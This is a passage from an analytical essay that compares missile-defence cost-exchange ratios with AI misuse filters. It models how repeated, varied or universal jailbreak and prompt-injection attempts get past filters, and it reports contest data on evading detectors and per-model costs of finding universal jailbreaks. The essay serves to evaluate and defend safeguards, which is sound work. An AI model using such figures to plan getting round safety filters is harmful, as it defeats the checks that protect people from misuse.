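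Kent's work helped turn McNamara against a large defence. McNamara also raised a political problem, telling Kent that if a defence saved 70 percent of the population, its critics would say, "Only 60 million dead."

Two decades later the Reagan administration adopted the cost-exchange ratio as a formal test. President Reagan wanted a defence good enough to make nuclear missiles pointless. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, his chief arms control negotiator, told an audience in Philadelphia that such a defence had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin". The last condition means that adding to the defence must cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome the addition, so the cost-exchange ratio must be above 1. An enemy that had to spend more on extra missiles than the defender spent to counter them might then prefer to negotiate. Nitze said the administration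 would not deploy a system that failed these tests, and Congress later wrote them into law.

### Attackers who cannot respond

Nitze's third condition makes sense for a contest between two superpowers. It matters much less when the attacker is poor, or when someone has launched a missile by mistake.

McNamara relied on this distinction in 1966. He advised against defending cities from the Soviet Union but recommended a "light" version of Nike-X against China, which had just tested a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles. It would have 480 Spartans and 455 Sprints and would cost about $4 billion, plus $200 million a year to run. He did not expect China to have many intercontinental missiles before the mid-1970s, and he doubted that those it had would be very reliable.

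McNamara estimated that a Chinese first strike with 25 missiles would kill 5 million Americans without a defence and none with one. With 75 missiles, the defence would reduce the deaths from 10 million to 1 million. He thought modest additions to the defence could keep the damage low until well after 1985, even as the Chinese force grew.

A defence can be worthwhile even with a poor cost-exchange ratio. At a ratio of 0.25, a defender must spend $4 to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. That is ruinous against an opponent with a similar budget, but tolerable if the opponent can raise only a few hundred million dollars a year. A defender can stay ahead as long as its budget is larger than the attacker's budget divided by the ratio. Many AI misusers also have much smaller budgets than the companies whose filters they try to get past.

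A light defence against the Soviet Union would do much less. McNamara estimated that the same system would reduce American deaths in a 1974 war from 100 million to 85 million, and that a "limited and low-cost reaction" could cancel the gain.

He also saw a use for it in protecting Minuteman silos. In his worst case for 1974, 280 Minutemen would survive a Soviet attack with a defence costing about $660 million, compared with only 90 without one. The defence could do its job even if hundreds of missiles were destroyed, because the US needed only enough missiles left to retaliate, whereas a city cannot absorb losses in that way.

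McNamara did not think the danger of accidents or nuclear blackmail was enough by itself to justify even the light system. Yet a light defence seems well suited to accidents, since a missile launched by mistake carries no extra decoys to beat it. A defence can be very effective against a threat and still cost more than the threat warrants.

### What the target is worth

The Pentagon's evaluation group, WSEG, had also objected in its 1959 study of Zeus that the cost-exchange ratio leaves out how much more a target may be worth to the defender than to the attacker.

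Suppose losing a refinery would cost its owner $2 billion, but an enemy would spend no more than $50 million to destroy it. If the cost-exchange ratio is 0.1, the defender needs to spend $500 million to make the attack cost more than the enemy will pay. That is ten times the enemy's limit, but the enemy gives up, and the defender is $1.5 billion better off than if it had lost the refinery. In general, the defence pays for itself when the cost-exchange ratio is higher than the target's value to the attacker divided by its value to the defender, which is only 0.025 in this example.

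This reasoning fails if the attacker cares as much as the defender does. McNamara thought the Soviet leaders saw their ability to destroy American cities as the foundation of their own security, so they had no obvious point at which to stop. It also fails if the attacker wants to use up the defender's interceptors. An attacker who launches a cheap drone at an empty field gains nothing from hitting the field, but may gain a good deal if the defender fires an expensive missile at the drone.

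The Modern War Institute at West Point makes a stronger version of the argument about value. It says critics who compare the price of an interceptor with the price of its target misunderstand air defence, which is a problem of reliability "under conditions of zero tolerance for failure". On this view, an interceptor is cheap if a single failure could have strategic consequences. That may be right about any one shot, but a battery also becomes unreliable when it runs out of interceptors.

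### The twelve-day war

In June 2025 Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel over twelve days. According to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, the United States reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-launched SM-3s, while Israel fired interceptors of its own. A THAAD interceptor costs about $15 million. The price of one type of SM-3 had risen from around $9 million to nearly $24 million.

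*Burn Rate*, from JINSA, a Washington institute that supports close military ties with Israel, estimates that Iran's missiles cost between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion and the American and Israeli interceptors between $1.48 billion and $1.58 billion. Iran's total was between 0.7 and 4.5 times the defenders', so it is unclear which side spent more. Comparing totals also differs slightly from the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of the next missile with that of the next interceptor.

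The bill would be higher on CSIS's figures. Replacing 150 THAADs at $15 million each would cost $2.25 billion, and 80 SM-3s would add between $0.7 billion and $1.9 billion. The American interceptors alone would then cost roughly $3 billion to $4.2 billion, or about 1.9 to 2.8 times JINSA's total for both countries. Part of the difference is in how many interceptors were counted as used. JINSA thought the United States had used about 14 percent of its THAADs, but 150 is 28 percent of the 534 that CSIS believed the United States had received.

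JINSA also estimated that the interceptors prevented $15 billion in property damage, besides saving many lives. This figure depends on guesses about where the missiles would have landed and what they would have destroyed, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If the American interceptors cost $4.2 billion, the defence cost less than the property it saved unless Israel's interceptors cost more than $10 billion.

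JINSA's claim that the war cost Iran up to 371 times as much as the United States is less useful. JINSA measures each country's costs against its GDP per head, but a government pays for missiles out of the whole economy, so this measure makes any poor country with a large population look close to exhaustion.

Iran's hit rate also rose by one to four percent when the defence relied mainly on one kind of interceptor, with THAADs making up more than 60 percent of those used. JINSA listed this among possible weaknesses that other countries might study.

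### How many interceptors were left in 2026?

The second war was much larger. The American campaign began on 28 February 2026 and ran for 39 days before a ceasefire. In the first four days Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?* After a week Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and its missile launches by 90 percent.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets during those 39 days, which probably explains much of the fall. A defender who can destroy launchers and factories does not have to match the attacker missile for missile. Zeus's critics left this out because nobody expected a nuclear war to last for weeks.

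The defence mostly worked. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park described the interception rates as high but not perfect. The attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they did not reduce what American and allied forces could do.

Stocks are classified, so outsiders estimate them from budget documents and reports of missiles fired. CSIS published different estimates in April (*Media Monitor*, 2026), May (Altman, 2026, *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report*) and July (Korte, 2026). In April and May, CSIS estimated that the United States had fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriots and between 190 and 290 THAADs. It subtracted those numbers from the prewar stock to estimate what was left.

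| CSIS estimate | Patriots before the war | Patriots left | THAADs before the war | THAADs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 2,330 | 900–1,270 | 360 | 70–170 |
| May 2026 | 2,500 | 1,070–1,440 | 400 | 110–210 |
| July 2026 | about 2,300 | 759–827 | 452 | 234–278 |

The July figure for Patriots before the war is calculated from the 65 percent that Army Times (2026) reported as used. The fall since April in the number left is mostly real, because fighting had resumed. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reported that CSIS had raised its estimate of the share used from 55 percent to 65 percent for this reason. A US official told ABC News that the figures roughly matched estimated rates of use.

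The estimate for THAADs rose while the war continued, almost certainly because CSIS had revised its starting figure. Its April estimate relied on documents that showed no deliveries to the United States from August 2023 until 2027. Defence Industry Europe's *CSIS report says rebuilding U.S. advanced weapons stockpiles after Iran war* quotes CSIS's explanation that newer schedules showed earlier orders already arriving. Going by the July numbers, the stock fell by 174 to 218, a little less than the April range for THAADs fired. New deliveries during the war could explain this, or CSIS may have narrowed its estimate of the number fired.

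The July estimate therefore looks like the better one for THAAD, but there are others. In August, Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) relayed a CNN report that nearly 80 percent of the THAADs were gone, which is what the top of CSIS's April range implies. The Heritage Foundation, another Washington think tank, thought about 200 THAADs and 1,500 Patriots remained, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China*. By all of these estimates, the United States had used a large part of both stocks in less than six months.

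The United States could not buy replacement interceptors quickly at any price. The Army signed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots in July, but Mark Cancian of CSIS told the BBC that a missile ordered now might take three to five years to arrive. Lockheed Martin was making 96 THAADs a year and planned to expand its capacity to 400. According to Altman, the final orders needed to replace the THAADs fired in the war would start arriving in mid-2029.

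Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate the war, partly because interceptor stocks were so low. Park warned that commanders might have to take more risks with interceptions. Army Times explained that this could mean saving interceptors for the most valuable targets. The Pentagon maintained that the military had everything it needed.

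In these conditions, an interceptor's price understates what the defender gives up by firing it. A Patriot costs about $4 million, but one fired in the Gulf in 2026 is also unavailable to the United States for a war in the Pacific before the end of the decade. Comparing the interceptor's price with the target's also leaves out this loss, so the cost-exchange ratio can make a defence look better than it is as easily as it can make it look worse.

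### Cheaper interceptors

The best-known ratio from the war compares a Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that costs about $50,000, with a $4 million Patriot, giving 0.0125, or 80 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, similarly noted that Iran's drones and missiles cost much less than the defences against them and that some still got through.

However, CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones, although Gulf states may have done so in the first days. The Americans used helicopters and aircraft with guns, and sometimes air-to-air missiles that cost about $1 million each. At that price the ratio is about 0.05, which is still poor. CSIS thought it better to fire such a missile than to let the drone through, but only as a short-term measure.

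Ukraine had to find something cheaper, because Russia sends Shaheds against it night after night. Its forces now ram many of them with small interceptor drones, which greatly improves the ratio even if most of the interceptors miss. If an interceptor costs $5,000 and one in three hits its target, stopping a $50,000 Shahed costs $15,000 on average, and the ratio is about 3.3. The radars and crews cost extra, but the attacker now spends more than the defender on each exchange.

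The war in Ukraine also pushed the United States to speed up its work on cheap interceptors, including the Coyote and Roadrunner drones. RUSI, a defence institute in London, argues that NATO should buy large stocks of such weapons and keep its scarce high-end interceptors for the missiles that require them. This would remove much of the advantage an attacker gets from mixing cheap drones with missiles, because the drones would no longer use up Patriot interceptors.

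Cheap interceptors can fix a poor cost-exchange ratio only against slow targets. A small drone cannot catch a ballistic missile, and CSIS knows of no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles in that role.

### Winning the exchange and losing the race

In *Running Twice as Fast to Stand Still*, missile analyst Hoffmann (2026) argues that the West's strategy against ballistic missiles is failing because its adversaries build them on an industrial scale. He points out that European countries seem to have no interceptors to spare while Russia's attacks on Ukraine grow heavier. He thinks the shortage should have surprised nobody because Western planning had rested on a fantasy.

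This can be true even if JINSA is right that interceptors saved Israel more than $13 billion. JINSA calculated the savings from a war that had ended. Israel and the United States already owned the interceptors, and once the missiles were in the air, firing at them was plainly better than letting them land. Hoffmann is concerned with the years that follow, in which each side decides how much more to build. JINSA itself estimated that the THAAD interceptors fired in those twelve days would take between three and eight years to replace.

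The cost-exchange ratio is relevant only to Hoffmann's concern. It predicts who will win a spending race if both sides keep going, and a defender who ignores it may find, as McNamara feared, that its spending has led to a larger attack. But the ratio leaves out the people and property that the defence saves, so it cannot show whether a particular interceptor was worth firing, or whether a defence would be worth having against an enemy who drops out of the race.

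To decide whether to build a defence, the defender needs to estimate how much damage would remain after the attacker had responded as fully as it could afford to. The defender can then weigh the reduction in damage, adjusted for the likelihood of an attack, against the cost of the defence and of any cheaper way to get the same protection. McNamara did most of this in 1966. By this test, the same kind of interceptor was worth building against China but not against the Soviet Union.

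## What do many attempts add up to when a filter stops most of them?

If a filter blocks someone's request, they can try again. The arithmetic is the same as for a Zeus battery that fired once at each of eleven missiles, with an 80 percent chance of stopping each one, and would probably let at least one through. Misuse filters can have much higher block rates than that, but a program can make far more than eleven attempts.

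### If every attempt has the same chance

Call the leak rate *p*, so that each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through and a chance 1 − *p* of failing. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *N* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

At a block rate of 99 percent, *p* is 0.01. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

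| Block rate | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 90% chance | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| 90% | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 69 | 230 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 693 | about 2,300 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 | about 23,000 | 10,000 |

If each attempt has probability *p* of getting through, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. When *p* is small, a 90 percent chance of at least one success takes about 2.3/*p* attempts. Each extra nine in the block rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by ten. Most attackers get through in fewer attempts than the average, because a few very unlucky ones raise the average.

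A developer who wants to keep the chance of any success below 10 percent over 10,000 attempts needs a filter that lets through no more than about one attempt in 95,000. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers let through 4.4 percent of machine-made test prompts, and at that rate an attacker would have a 90 percent chance of at least one success within 52 attempts. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are.

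### Why variety helps more than repetition

Suppose a filter always blocks 99 percent of possible requests and always misses the other 1 percent. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1 percent chance of success, the same as after one attempt. An attacker who makes a fresh random pick for each of the 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one request that the filter misses.

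Most filters probably fall between this case and one in which every request has the same chance of getting through. Statisticians often describe such variation with a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average leak rate is 1 percent, but half of all requests get through less than once in 16,000 attempts, while about one in forty gets through more than 10 percent of the time.

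Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact chance that *N* attempts at one randomly chosen request all fail:

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. With the parameters above, the chance of at least one success is as follows.

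| Attempts | New random request each time | One random request, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Repeating a request helps less because each failure is evidence that the attacker has picked a hard one. After *n* failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + *n*). This chance falls from 1 in 100 at the start to 1 in 1,100 after 100 failures. Switching to a new random request returns it to 1 in 100.

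Variety helps an attacker most when any of many answers would do. An attacker who wants one particular answer can only vary how they ask, which helps to the extent that it changes the filter's chance of missing the request.

In the beta example, the chance of continued failure eventually shrinks in proportion to *N*^−0.1, so ten times as many attempts reduce it by only about a fifth. Tests on real models show the same kind of slowdown. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts to get leading models to answer 159 harmful requests. Each request alone followed the simple formula, but the average success rate across requests rose much more slowly because a few requests were very hard. For one small model, Llama 3 8B, no requests were that hard. Every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, and the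 model's average success rate rose faster than the others'.

Forecasts can also underestimate the effect of repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each request and used the beta distribution to forecast the success rate after 1,000. Their forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 12 for a simpler method that put each request's observed leak rate into the formula for independent attempts. The simpler method treated any request that had failed 100 times as impossible, whereas the beta distribution allows for requests that are very unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

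Developers have published more data on success rates by number of attempts for prompt injection than for misuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that another person's AI model will read, such as an email. A misuse filter judges what the user asks for instead, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same. The table compares measured success rates with those the simple formula predicts from the first-attempt rate. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic. The security firm Gray Swan developed the tests, which changed over time, so not all the models' rates can be compared.

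| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

In another test, Claude Opus 5 operated a computer in 14 different scenarios, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about nine of them. Similarly, when Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, 9 percent of attempts succeeded, yet all 200 attempts failed in 9 of the 40 scenarios. Clustering like this can help the defender, because fixing one weak scenario may prevent most of the successful attacks.

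### How many attempts did people need?

The attackers in these tests were mostly automated or used attacks that people had written earlier. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 839 people submitted 461,640 prompt injections over two rounds. Participants tried to make an AI email assistant send a message that its user had not asked for. They knew which defences were in place, received feedback on each submission and were not penalised for failed attempts.

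The organisers counted how many submissions each team made before its first success. The averages below cover the first round. The last column covers one of the contest's tasks, stealing a figure from another email, with the assistant running on GPT-4o-mini. It gives the share of teams that ever succeeded.

| Defence | Average submissions before first success | Standard deviation | Teams that succeeded at the theft task |
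|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the text | 89 | 426 | 60% |
| TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activity for signs that it has strayed from its task | 159 | 519 | 44% |
| Language model that looks for hidden instructions | 506 | 948 | 32% |

These averages understate the difficulty because they leave out every team that gave up. The number of submissions needed also varied widely. If all attempts had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would roughly equal the average. Here it is 1.9 to 4.8 times the average, so the chance must have varied a good deal between teams or tasks. A typical successful team probably needed far fewer submissions than the average, while a few needed thousands.

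Teams also learned as they went. Against the text classifier, they averaged 157 submissions on the contest's first level and about 50 on each of the other three. The levels differed in difficulty, but teams often worked out a strategy on one and reused it on the next. The simple formula and the beta distribution both leave out this learning, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

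In the first round, about 180,000 submissions got past a defence undetected, but only about 3,000 of them made the assistant send the right content to the right address. The assistant tried to send an email in 4 percent of the undetected cases and 19 percent of the detected ones, which suggests that disguising an attack tends to weaken it. In the formula, *p* should be the chance that an attempt both gets past the filter and works, because the leak rate alone overstates the attacker's chances.

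The contest also provides evidence on how much protection several layers give. The organisers later ran four detectors on 25,323 attacks that had made the assistant try to send an email. Individually, the detectors missed 39.6, 23.9, 11.9 and 0.6 percent of them. If the detectors had failed independently, about 0.007 percent of the attacks would have got past all four. In fact, 0.2 percent did, about 30 times as many.

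The most similar detectors had the most overlap in the attacks they missed. Two versions of TaskTracker both missed 7.3 percent of attacks, more than two and a half times the rate expected if their misses were independent. One of those versions and the text classifier both missed 11 percent, only slightly more than the expected 9.5 percent. ARI's figure for five independent layers is therefore probably too optimistic. Stacking defences still helped a lot. Only 17 percent of teams succeeded at the theft task against all the defences at once, and in the second round, when the defences had been improved, nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini.

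### A success rate needs an attempt count

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate as the share of harmful requests for which it eventually worked. That number means little unless they also say how many attempts they allowed.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack methods on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. The first method had a success rate of 32 percent with one attempt per request, and the second had 64 percent with up to 25. When both got up to five attempts, the first method's rate was 66 percent and the second's was 16 percent. Which method looked stronger therefore depended on the set-up. The attempt limit may not explain the whole reversal, because the five-attempt set-up also reduced the number of separate searches the second method could run.

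Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two methods of attacking GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the other.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 undisguised harmful requests. When they made each request once, their strictest automated evaluator found no harmful answers. When they made each request 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was 42 percent. If the chance of a harmful answer were the same for every request, it would have to be about 0.7 percent per attempt for half of the requests to succeed within 100 attempts. Making each of the 50 requests once would then produce no harmful answers about 70 percent of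 the time. So a perfect score on a small test with one attempt per request is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Long runs of failed attempts are more informative, but only about attackers like the ones who failed. After 6,000 prompt injections failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) warned that this did not guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail. Even if every attempt had the same chance of success, a leak rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce 6,000 failures in a row about 5 percent of the time.

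Repeated attempts also magnify the evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator that wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful will report a false success for 63 percent of requests after 100 attempts each. When Nguyen and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the success rate for Llama 2 rose to 100 percent, although some answers were incoherent.

They recommend reporting a curve of success rate against the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison of developers' prompt injection reports, Anthropic showed how success rose with more attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta showed no such increase. OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, however, count a failure if the model fails on any of several attempts.

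Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead propose a single score that gives less credit to attacks that need more calls to the model, reasoning that each call is another chance to detect the attacker. A success on the first call counts in full, while one that uses the whole allowance loses a fifth of its value. The size of this penalty is arbitrary. In their tests, one method lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models because it always used its full allowance of 20 rounds. A curve is more useful to a developer, who can read off the risk for whatever number of attempts seems realistic.

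### Finding a jailbreak once and using it many times

So far, each success has required its own run of attempts, but a universal jailbreak changes the sum. The attacker pays a search cost *S* to find it, and afterwards each use costs little more than the query. If a query costs *c* and the jailbreak works a fraction *r* of the time, the total cost of *K* successes is

*S* + *K* × *c*/*r*

Suppose an ordinary attempt succeeds once in 1,000 tries, while a universal jailbreak takes 20,000 attempts to find and then works half the time. An attacker who wants a single success needs about 1,000 ordinary attempts on average, or about 20,000 if they search for the jailbreak first. For 1,000 successes, they would need about a million ordinary attempts, but only 22,000 with the jailbreak, including the search. The jailbreak takes fewer attempts overall if the attacker wants more than about 20 successes.

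The developer can reverse this result by blocking the jailbreak quickly. If it yields only ten successes before it is blocked, each success takes about 2,000 attempts, twice as many as with the ordinary method. An attacker who shares the jailbreak widely gets more value from it before it is blocked, but the developer may also notice it sooner.

An attacker without a universal jailbreak still gains by repeating a request that has worked. In the beta example, a request that gets through on its first attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting through on the next, ten times the average, because the attacker has probably found one of the filter's weak spots. A warhead that gets through doesn't improve the odds for later warheads unless it destroys a battery's radar and leaves the area undefended.

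Prompt injections are easy to reuse. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every AI agent that summarises it, which spreads the effort of finding a working injection over a thousand victims. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest, unchanged, on models that the contest had not used. The attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 percent against GPT-5 mini and 23 percent against GPT-5. Old attacks may therefore be less useful against newer models, but some still work.

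### One success or many

Suppose an attacker makes 230 attempts against a filter that blocks 99 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, 2.3 of them succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success is 90 percent.

This filter is very effective against a fraudster. Without it, all 230 attempts might have worked, so it prevents 99 percent of the harm. To get back to 230 successes, the fraudster would need 23,000 attempts, which may cost more than the fraud brings in. But if someone needs only one answer to build a mass-casualty weapon, the same filter reduces their chance of success only from near certainty to 90 percent.

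A 99.99 percent block rate would reduce that chance to about 2 percent over 230 attempts, but 23,000 attempts would bring it back to 90 percent. The relevant number is the total across everyone trying, because it makes little difference who succeeds. On this calculation, a hundred people making 230 attempts each are as dangerous as one person making 23,000.

The filter does better if building a weapon requires several answers. At a 99 percent block rate, someone who makes 230 attempts at each of ten separate answers has about a 90 percent chance of getting any given one, but only about a 35 percent chance of getting all ten. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the attacker can use it for every question.

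Variation between requests also affects the two kinds of harm differently. In the beta example, 100 repeats of one random request produce one success on average, the same as 100 independent attempts. But the successes are concentrated among fewer attackers, so 78 percent get none and the rest average between four and five each. This reduces single-success harm, because the chance of any success falls from 63 to 22 percent, but cumulative harm doesn't change because the average number of successes is the same.

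Fraudsters can make cumulative harm worse by abandoning the requests that fail and reusing the ones that work. If they find a universal jailbreak that works half the time, a filter that blocked 99 percent of attempts in tests will stop only half of theirs.

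## What does it cost to get past a filter, and to run one?

In July 2026, an attacker with the right tools could spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for one leading AI model. For two others, the same kind of search would probably have cost more than $14,000. The best filters need little computing, so the defender's larger burdens are the work of improving them and the legitimate requests they block by mistake.

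### The AI Security Leaderboard

The cost figures for attackers come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that attacked four leading models under nearly identical conditions. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, put together another 500 by hand.

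Testing every candidate jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. They had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. The researchers tested those that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak in that domain if it worked on at least 75 percent.

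An answer counted as a success only if all three automated evaluators agreed that it was one. When checked against 600 answers labelled by people, the evaluators wrongly reported a success for 2.3 percent of the failed attempts and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Cost of finding one by random search |
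|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert had not tailored the candidates to any particular model, but 77 percent of them were universal in at least one domain against Grok, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. Both sets did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more reliably, without finding new ones.

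Filters may explain some of the differences between domains. The researchers also made each request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the provider blocked it before the model began to answer. For Grok and Gemini, the providers blocked more than 80 percent of the biological requests but hardly any of the radiological, explosives or cyber ones. Biology was also the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. However, Grok's provider blocked 39 percent of the chemical requests, and random search still found jailbreaks there. OpenAI blocked few chemical or explosives requests at this stage, yet GPT-5.6 Sol held up in both domains, so other safeguards must have protected it.

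### How FAR.AI calculated the price

The $58 is an average, the total spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. With 63 jailbreaks, the total comes to about $3,700. The count includes any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the technical report lists none for Grok in biology. The report therefore does not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

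An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so an appendix to the report estimates the cost for someone who stops at the first. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. Any survivor gets a full test on 103 requests, the sample size that a standard calculation gives for telling an 85 percent success rate from a 75 percent one. The expected cost is roughly

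price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

Suppose a query costs 5 cents and one candidate in ten passes the quick test. Nine in ten candidates then take 8 queries each, and the tenth takes 103. The average is 17.5 queries per candidate, which costs about 88 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker tries 50 on average and spends about $44.

The redundancy factor raises the price when the successful candidates resemble one another. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one technique amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. This argument is doubtful for an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own pool, because the first success comes just as soon whether or not the successes are alike. The factor makes more sense as an allowance for other attackers, whose collections might lack the one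 technique that works.

By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. An attacker who skipped the quick test and gave every candidate the full one would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much. The estimates also depend heavily on the method used. For Grok's cyber domain, the appendix gives $206, while the announcement gives $24, apparently the simple average for that domain. However, the models stayed in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

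If no candidate works, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers instead estimate the largest share of candidates that could plausibly work. If 0.3 percent worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 candidates in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to try more than 333 on average. Converting such a limit into dollars gives the lower bound of $14,200.

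The true cost could be slightly above $14,200 or unlimited. Timm and colleagues also give this same figure for every model and domain where no jailbreak was found, although their formula uses each model's own query prices. We therefore can't use it to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the price leaves out

The lower bound applies only to someone who searches at random among these building blocks. FAR.AI used attacks fixed in advance and left out methods that adapt to the model's replies. Adaptive methods are often stronger, though more complicated and expensive. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models for which FAR.AI had found none.

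In other ways the prices are too low. FAR.AI assumed that the attacker already had its tools, and its formula counts only the cost of queries, leaving out the attacker's working time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI acknowledges in the announcement that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured how long it takes to get past their safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies reported that every system the institute tested could still be broken. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour cost rose from about $17 to $700. Davies found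 only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and credited the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards.

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaking reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1 percent for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7 percent for its much stronger Opus 4.6.

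Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released since FAR.AI's test. It puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7 percent (about one in 18) for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent (about one in 71) for GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because an attack that works once may be far from universal.

### The developer's running costs

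Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, described in January 2025, were a pair, one reading the user's request and the other the model's answer as it appeared. They added 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38 percent of real users' requests. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking them.

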